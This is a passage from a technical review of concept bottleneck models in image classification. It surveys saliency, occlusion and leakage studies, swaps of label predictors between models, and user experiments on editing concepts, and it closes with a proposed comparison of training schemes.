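A concept score based on the wrong evidence can also undermine corrections. As *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* explains, a label predictor f trained on g's scores learns to use them according to what they track in practice. If the "curved beak" score mostly tracks the species, f uses it as evidence of the species. When a person corrects the score by looking at the beak, the new value describes the beak's shape, but f still uses it as evidence of the species.

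### Saliency maps

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a chosen output, to look for the parts of an image a model used to predict bird concepts. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes a baseline image (here, random noise) into the photograph and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way.

They made separate saliency maps for solid, spotted and striped wings and averaged them into one map for "wing pattern". The averaged map covered the whole bird in both the joint and independent models. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. They used training photographs on which both models had predicted the concepts correctly, so unfamiliar images and wrong predictions can't explain the result.

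Margeloiu and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to f, to measure how much each concept contributes to the species prediction. They compared the results with those for an f that receives the true concepts, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. The R² with this f was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. Between the sequential and joint models, it was only 0.07. They conclude that both models use the predicted concepts as stand-ins for information about the label.

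The low values have other possible causes. A sequential or joint f can reasonably give less weight to concepts that g predicts badly. The bird concepts also overlap so much that two label predictors could make the same predictions with different weights. Comparing models of the same kind trained from different random starts would show how much disagreement to expect from the random start alone.

Saliency maps are also limited evidence. They show which parts of an image an output is sensitive to, but not what information the model took from there. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to bottlenecks. Some methods locate the evidence in the network's last image layer, but Huang, Song and colleagues note in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) that a position in that layer doesn't necessarily represent the same position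 in the photograph.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless used such maps to test many more concepts. They placed a box 90 pixels wide around the peak of each concept's map and checked whether it contained the annotated body part. In standard bottleneck models built on eight different image networks, the box contained the part in 11.7% to 26.2% of cases. The box covers about 16% of an image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, so these figures are not far from what random placement would give. Hard models did slightly better on six of the eight networks, but their scores ranged from 10.4% to 28.1%. Among the standard models, the one with the highest species accuracy, 81.5%, located the body parts least often.

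Their own model predicts concepts from individual regions instead of an average over the whole image. It scored 42.4% to 70.5%, with similar or better species accuracy. However, its maps come from its own region scores, while the other models' maps come from a saliency method, so part of the difference may be due to how the maps were produced.

### Covering the relevant part

A more direct test is to hide the body part a concept describes and see whether the concept's score changes. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a standard bottleneck model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and removing the bird's head from the image lowered it only to 82.7%.

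*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) compares how much a concept's score changes when the relevant part of an image is covered with how much it changes when an unrelated part is covered. The images show birds, everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls, and simple squares and triangles. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

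| Images | Model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

In the bird photographs, the choice of which part to cover made little difference. In one photograph, the model predicted the same tail colour with the tail hidden. The averages include concepts that the bird lacks, whose scores may stay near zero whatever is covered, but this doesn't explain why the two columns are so similar.

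Raman and colleagues suggest concept embedding models as a partial remedy because their scores change less when something irrelevant changes. The table gives little support for this. On the bird images, the embedding model's scores barely respond to changes in the relevant part either, and on the simple shapes, they respond almost as much to changes in the wrong shape as to changes in the right one.

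The ordinary bottleneck used mostly the right region on the simple shapes, where the concepts were independent. But an algorithm that searched for the most damaging changes outside that region could move a concept's score across the full range from 0 to 1. The altered images are unlike anything the model would normally receive, so this result is stronger evidence of fragility than of what the model usually relies on.

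When concepts are correlated, g can be accurate without using the relevant region at all. Raman and colleagues derive a bound for a model that already knows some concepts perfectly and uses them as clues to another, such as a yellow belly as a clue to a yellow tail. If there are s clues, each occurs in at least a share β of images and each is right with probability at least 1 − α, some predictor has an error of at most

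α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no clue occurs, assuming the clues are independent. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is about 0.08, so a model could predict the tail colour correctly 92% of the time without using the tail pixels.

Machine-labelled models have the same problem. When Jeon, Lee and colleagues blacked out the region where each concept appeared in CUB images, the concept scores of existing models kept 87–90% of their value (*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, 2025).

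*SUB* (2025) changes a trait instead of hiding it, using generated pictures of known bird species with one trait replaced by another. Bottleneck models that scored up to 96.7% on the ordinary bird concepts detected the new trait at most 45.7% of the time, while people detected it 94.0% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models tended to answer "absent" when a trait didn't fit the rest of the bird. Some of the failures may come from the pictures being artificial, although people had little difficulty with them.

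### How the training data affect the evidence

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary bottleneck models can learn to base concept predictions on the right part of the image. Each image contains three playing cards, the concepts are the individual cards, and the label is the type of poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, about 70–80% of the positive relevance for a concept fell on the right card. For a standard model, the share was about 30–40%, roughly what an even spread over three cards would give.

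They then gave each type of hand a single fixed set of cards, which made the concept labels class-level. The two, three and four of hearts now always appeared together, so the model did not need to distinguish them. For most concepts, the relevance no longer fell on the right card, even though concept accuracy was 99.99%. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was one of the exceptions.

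The results for chest x-rays were less clear. When models were trained with labels for each x-ray, their maps differed between findings and often fell within the areas radiologists had outlined, whether the models were trained jointly or g was trained separately. But even for the best finding, on average less than 40% of the relevance lay inside the outline. When models were trained with class-level labels, their maps highlighted much the same area for every finding. These models also had far fewer training images and predicted the findings less accurately, so the type of label may not be the only reason for the difference.

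### What the displayed scores can predict

The CUB audit tests whether the label depends on anything besides the concept scores and whether the scores are based on the right evidence. For the first test, it freezes a trained model and fits a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, the model may be using information that the scores don't contain. A second probe uses the rounded scores.

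| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Gap in points | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 69.5% |
| Joint | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 38.8% |
| Joint | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | 52.1% |

The embedding model's extra accuracy has an obvious source, because its f receives a list of numbers for each concept while the user sees only one score. A linear probe on the full lists reached 75.0% with class-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the model's own accuracy in both cases. This is the audit's evidence that a linear probe is strong enough for the task. A non-linear probe might still recover more from the scores themselves, which would make the gap smaller.

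The joint model's gap of 3.6 points is harder to interpret, because its f has no input besides the scores. The gap could instead arise because f is trained together with g, while the probe is trained afterwards on frozen scores. The audit reports this difference but includes no probe of the joint model's internal values that could settle the question.

A small gap also doesn't show that the scores are free of leakage, because the probe can use leaked information too. Parisini and colleagues address this with leakage scores that compare predicted concepts with true ones. In the audit, rounding the joint model's scores lowered accuracy by 5.1 points with per-image labels but only 0.6 with class-level labels. Class-level labels already identify the species in zeros and ones, so rounding removes little information about it.

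The audit also compares the embedding model's rounded concepts with the 200 species lists. On average, the closest list differed in about four of the 112 concepts. For about a fifth of the photographs, the model predicted a species other than the one with the closest list. In those cases, a user who checked the displayed concepts against a field guide would often identify a different species from the one the model predicted.

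### How species information enters the scores

The audit varies design choices within one type of model to find out which ones put species information into the scores. The model divides the photograph into locations, compares the features at each location with a learned pattern for each concept, and takes the best match as the concept's score. A linear probe then predicts the species using only the frozen scores.

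The main change is to the image network. ResNet50 lets each feature draw on most or all of the photograph, while BagNet limits each feature to a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. All the models in the table were trained on class-level labels and had separate features for each concept.

| Image network | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
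| BagNet, 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The first row shows that scores can carry a lot of species information even without joint training, because g can fit class-level labels by recognising the species. Limiting g to 33-pixel patches cut the probe's species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% achievable from the workers' own labels.

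According to the audit, most of the species information came from context beyond a local patch. But some of the drop occurred because small patches can't show the shape of a whole wing or a pattern that spreads across several parts. Concept errors also more than doubled, though some of them probably involve traits that aren't visible in the photograph.

Joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The label loss therefore made the scores reflect the species more and the concepts less. The size of the effect probably depends on the design, because the ordinary joint model in the same audit kept a concept accuracy of 94.8%.

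When all the concepts shared one set of features, concept accuracy and the probe's accuracy both fell, to 77.2% and 20.6% with 33-pixel patches. The audit attributes this to its scoring rule, which measures only the direction of a feature vector, so one vector can't match both a wing's colour and its pattern unless the model learns nearly the same direction for both.

In an ordinary bottleneck, the length of the feature vector matters too, since a concept's logit is

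w · z = |w| |z| cos θ

where z is the feature vector, w is the concept's weight vector and θ is the angle between them. In a separate experiment, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%. The audit concludes that length carries species information. Another possibility is that fixed lengths confine the scores to such a narrow range that f has difficulty learning from them.

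The audit does not test every combination of these choices, and changing the image network may alter more than the patch size. It therefore presents the results as evidence of how species information enters the scores, not as exact measurements of each cause.

### The head as a proxy for other parts

In the model with 33-pixel patches, the audit needs no saliency method to trace each concept score to the exact patch that produced it. It counts a patch as correct if its centre lies within about 34 pixels of the annotated body part. The table gives the share of correct patches.

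| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on class-level labels, the model used a bird's head to predict concepts about other body parts. The head often reveals the species, and the species determines every concept label, so in training the head predicts tail colour as well as the tail does. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because they vary within a species, but the model still locates the tail and legs very poorly.

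A stricter test uses pairs of concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a black wing and a black tail. The model passes if the patch is nearer to the correct part than to the other one. It passed 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%. Both tests include only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose body part was visible, so they leave out concepts that it reported by mistake.

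The occlusion test blurs the relevant body part and measures how far the concept's score falls. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, this lowered the score by 0.437 on average, or 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. The average drop was 0.755 for head concepts and 0.135 for the rest, which again suggests that the model takes much of its evidence from the head.

In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the body part a concept describes lowered its score by only 0.034 on average. This drop was 0.017 larger than for a random area and 0.003 larger than for an unrelated body part. But the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who compared the concept scores before and after would see almost nothing that explained the new prediction.

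However, small changes in a probability can hide larger changes in the model. If a concept's logit falls from 8 to 4, its probability drops by less than 0.02. According to the audit, the size of the drops should also not be compared between the two models, because the models differ in image network, cropping and scale. The audit covers only one dataset and does not test whether poorly grounded scores make corrections less effective.

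### Swapping label predictors between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test whether f depends on a code that only its own g produces. They train several joint models from different random starts and connect the concept predictor g of one to the label predictor f of another. Scores that mean what their names suggest should work with any f, but the swap should fail if f depends on such a code.

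On the bird dataset, with λ = 1, five joint models averaged 70.7% accuracy with their own label predictors and 70.2% with each other's. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez shuffled which concept was which, accuracy fell to about 0.5%, so the label predictor f depends on the identity of each concept.

They then lowered λ on a simple task with coloured shapes, ten concepts and five classes. At λ = 1, accuracy was 100% with and without swaps. At λ = 0.01, matched models still reached 99.6%, but swapped ones fell to 20.5%, about chance. The predicted concepts agreed with the true ones only 51.6% of the time. Each pair of g and f had learned its own code, which the matched accuracy did not show.

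To prevent this, they train one g with five label predictors and randomly hide some concepts from each predictor. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after swaps from 26.1% to 48.6%. It helped little at λ = 0.01, where accuracy after swaps was 27.1%.

The successful swaps on the birds are compatible with the CUB audit, because a swap can reveal a code that differs between models but not a shortcut that all the models share. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used class-level concept labels, and their label predictors were 99.5% accurate when given the true concepts, so each label predictor f had learned to map each species' list of concepts to its name. If every concept predictor g recognises the species from the head and outputs that list, the swaps will succeed even though no model looks at the tail.

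Different models can also encode leaked information in similar ways. The LessWrong post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* describes joint models trained on per-image bird labels. As in the correction experiments with such labels, the joint models were far more accurate than sequential models, so their concept scores carried a lot of extra information. One joint model's label predictor could still use another's scores almost as well as its own.

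This depended on the models all starting from the same pretrained image network, as those of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also did. Models trained from scratch did not share their codes in the same way, although they were also much less accurate. The codes of the pretrained models were similar but not identical, since a small classifier could tell with 82–98% accuracy which of two models had produced a set of scores.

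A sequential model's f even did better with a joint model's concept scores than with those from its own g, although it had never trained on the joint model's scores. The joint g must therefore have encoded much of the extra information by raising and lowering concept scores in ways that this f could already use.

Averages over many photographs can also hide unstable concepts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's five concept predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for one groove-billed ani, a black bird, which the model classified as a shiny cowbird. Their swaps covered only ordinary bottlenecks, and they left concept embedding models, which had the largest gap in the audit, for future work.

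## Studies with human users

Simulated corrections assume a user who knows which concept predictions are wrong and what the true values are. Researchers in medical imaging still rely on this assumption. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tests a concept model for cancer scans by replacing only the wrong concept values. This raised diagnostic AUC by 0.139 on nodules but by only 0.011 on masses. The paper leaves to future work tests in which radiologists choose what to correct.

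Few good studies have tested explainable AI in general with clinicians. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI predictions from medical images. They rejected another 90 papers after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. In several of the 51 studies, concept-based explanations were associated with better ratings and better decisions, but Ud Din and colleagues consider the evidence fragile. They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

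### Two experiments with 705 people

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two online experiments with members of the public. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, a familiar task with debatable concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, an unfamiliar task with visible concepts such as "striped chest". Two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately and agreed on 74% of the email labels and 90% of the bird labels.

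Each participant worked under one of four conditions. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's predicted label. A third group saw the label and the concepts the model had detected. The fourth saw both and could also click on the concepts to edit them and see whether the predicted label changed.

Both models used independent training and had six concepts, three indicating each class. With the annotated concepts as input, f classified 93% of the test emails and all the test sparrows correctly. Each participant judged ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten, so a participant who always followed its advice would score 80%.

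| Help | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On the emails, participants with any kind of help did better than those with none, and the three helped groups did not differ significantly overall. Seeing concepts may have helped people reject the model's wrong predictions. When the model was wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. But the group with editable concepts, which saw the same information, had no significant advantage over the label-only group on these emails.

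On the bird task, both concept groups did significantly better than the group without help, and the label-only group did not. But neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group, so the results don't show that concepts are better than a label alone.

Most of the improvement on the birds came from people following correct advice. The overall figures imply that, when the model was wrong, unaided participants were right about 70% of the time and the helped groups only 50–60%. These differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that seeing the concepts helped people avoid the model's mistakes.

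The instructions may also explain some of the benefit of concepts. Everyone saw three example photographs of each sparrow, but only the concept groups received a list of the six features, with the species each one suggested and pictures showing where to look. The list itself teaches people how to tell the two sparrows apart. Giving the same list to a label-only group would show how much the model's concept predictions add.

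On the bird task, Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures came from the group without help. To keep the groups equal in size, they stopped assigning people completely at random after the first 400. The results were the same when they analysed only those 400. If the people in that group who passed the checks were more careful than average, the comparison may understate the benefit of help.

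### Who edited the concepts

Participants changed the concepts the model got wrong more often than those it got right. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. For birds, they changed 33% and 5%. They still left most wrong concepts alone, although they were instructed to make the concepts match their own judgement even when they agreed with the label. People might edit less without that instruction.

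On the emails, editing had no clear effect on accuracy, which was 82% when participants edited a concept and 83% when they did not. On the birds, accuracy was 88% with an edit and 79% without. The difference remained when Bogani and colleagues compared only people who had edited at least once, so better participants editing more doesn't fully explain it. But people may have edited when they could see the features clearly, or after they had already decided on the species.

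About a third of the participants who could edit never did so (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the birds). Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on the birds from 83% to 86%. The difference between this and the label-only group's 79% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

This comparison has a self-selection problem because it drops the less engaged people from the editing group but keeps their counterparts in the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that engagement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same exclusion produced no comparable improvement on the emails. It did move the email results in the same direction, though. The editing group's odds of a correct answer, relative to having no help, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 on the emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 on the birds. Keeping everyone in their original group gives a fairer comparison,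 83% against 79%, and that difference is not significant.

Even among people who edited concepts, the advantage over the label-only group was significant only for birds that the model had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people who edited were right 65% of the time, not significantly more often than the label-only group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that editing concepts helps people catch wrong predictions, which is the main purpose of editing in oversight.

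### Trust in the model

Overall trust did not differ significantly between the three helped groups in either experiment. After excluding people who never edited, Bogani and colleagues found that editors agreed less than the label-only group with one of the eight trust statements, that the system performs better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, the median was 3.5 for editors and 4 for the label-only group on the emails, and 4 and 5 on the birds. The difference appeared on the same statement in both experiments, so chance is a less likely explanation, but self-selection affects this comparison too.

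Lower trust is useful only if it matches the model's reliability. In this study, the model was right 80% of the time and unaided participants were right 73–76% of the time, so the statement was true. Editors may have underrated the model because they paid more attention to its concept errors.

An exploratory analysis of the bird data suggests that such errors can make people reject good advice. Each extra concept error lowered the odds of following a correct label by an estimated 28% among participants who could not edit the concepts, but the odds did not fall among those who could. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was clearly different from zero on its own.

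Panousis and Marcos also asked people how much they trusted concept models. Trust tended to be slightly lower for the more accurate models and was only moderately related to how few concepts a model used. It was much more closely related to a score that combines accuracy, how few concepts the model used, and how many of the displayed concepts are correct. The participants rated explanations, so the results don't show whether people would know when to reject a prediction.

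### Clinicians and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, by Furby and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments. In the first, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten skin images showed melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the images. Every clinician could change its 22 concepts with sliders, and the seven who did were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not. Every clinician had the model's help, so the experiment can't show whether that help improved their diagnoses.

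Furby and colleagues argue that editing made the clinicians' trust more realistic. On images where a clinician edited nothing, the clinician's diagnosis matched the model's first prediction 82% of the time, well above the model's accuracy. On images with edits, it matched 66% of the time. But clinicians are more likely to edit when they disagree with a prediction, so lower agreement on those images is expected. Agreement is also a poor measure of trust, since two experts can reach the same diagnosis independently.

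In the second experiment, 104 people played Blackjack in eight groups of 13. Half received suggestions from a model that was 98.9% accurate, and half from one that was 81.3% accurate. With the better model, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time if they also saw its concepts and 84.6% if they saw only its suggestions. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Across both models, the benefit of seeing concepts was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

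Letting players edit the concepts brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so. There was no separate group without a model. Everyone played the first game without one, with an accuracy of 74.4%, but players may have improved in later games through practice. With the better model, every group would have done better by always following the model's suggestions.

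Furby and colleagues also found that the edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but improved only the worse Blackjack model's suggestions. They conclude that people and models rely on different concepts. Another reason may be that users made many of the edits to explore how the model responded, rather than to correct it. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the clinicians' 93 edits and 160 of the players' 243 this way.

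The training scheme could also matter, but Furby and colleagues don't say which one they used. The clinicians' model came from SkinCon, the dataset on which Shin and colleagues found that even perfect corrections made sequential and joint models worse.

Edits by real people can work well in other settings. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender in which users edited a list of concepts describing their interests, and these edits improved its recommendations by 20–47%. Users are probably better than any model at identifying their own interests, whereas a clinician can misread a skin image.

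### People who are wrong or unsure

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied how people express doubt about concepts. They asked 89 online workers to each label all 28 concept groups on two bird photographs. Workers selected every option they found plausible and gave each a probability, such as 70% for a dagger-shaped bill and 30% for a pointed one.

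Most workers gave reasonably accurate probabilities, but a few gave very poor ones. On average, workers overestimated the probability of likely options and underestimated that of unlikely ones, and they often chose exactly 0 or 100. Some of these apparent errors come from the class-level labels that Collins and colleagues used as the correct answers.

Collins and colleagues then gave these answers to trained concept embedding models as corrections. Some answers turned a wrong species prediction into a right one, and others did the reverse. This happened even when the procedure chose which concepts to correct using information that no real user would have. Training on uncertain labels reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The workers labeled concepts without seeing a model's predictions, so they might behave differently when correcting a model.

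The original bird annotators could mark an answer as "probably", which someone has to convert to a number before f can use it. Collins and colleagues found that the choice of number could greatly change accuracy.

One response is to ask for help only when it is likely to be worth having. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept predictor an extra output that means "ask the person". Training uses examples of the person's answers, so the model can learn where that person tends to be right. A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and asking adds a cost a. The best policy is to ask when

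P(person is right) − P(model is right) > a

With a = 0.05, if a model is 85% likely to be right, it is worth consulting a person who is 95% likely to be right, but not one who is 88% likely.

One study tested a model that could ask simulated people for concepts or labels. On the bird dataset, their concept errors were based on the annotators' recorded uncertainty, and the option to ask them about concepts did not improve species accuracy. Asking for the label itself was more useful on a task whose concepts could not separate some classes, such as cats and deer.

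### An experiment to compare the training schemes

None of these experiments compares independent and joint training with live users. Bogani and colleagues used only independent training, and Collins and colleagues used joint training but had no live users. Pugnana and colleagues tested with simulated people. They mainly used independent training, partly because their proof requires that label errors don't change g, and they report similar results for joint models.

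The simulations suggest a difference between training methods, because leakage can make corrections increase the error. Almudévar and colleagues also found this when they corrected several concepts. However, Bogani and colleagues' participants made only about one edit per bird, and some of those edits may have reversed earlier ones. In Koh and colleagues' simulations on birds, the error fell substantially only after several groups of corrections. Users may therefore rarely see the advantage that independent training has after full correction, while joint training's higher initial accuracy would help every user.

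A direct test would train independent, sequential and joint models on the same data and randomly assign each person to one model, with either fixed or editable concepts. All six groups would receive the same lesson about the concepts. Edits would set a concept to 0 or 1 in every model, which avoids the percentile rule for logits. The independent and sequential models could share one g, so their users would see identical concept predictions, and any difference in the effect of the same edit would come from f.

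The experiment would need two sets of images. On the first, all three models would make the same initial predictions, to isolate the effect of editing. The second would be a random sample, so that users could benefit from a more accurate model. Repeating the test with some concepts removed would show whether leaked information helps users or causes their corrections to make predictions worse. The main analysis should include people who never edit. With about 85 people per group, as in Bogani and colleagues' experiments, each version would need about 510 participants, and more if the differences between training schemes are small.
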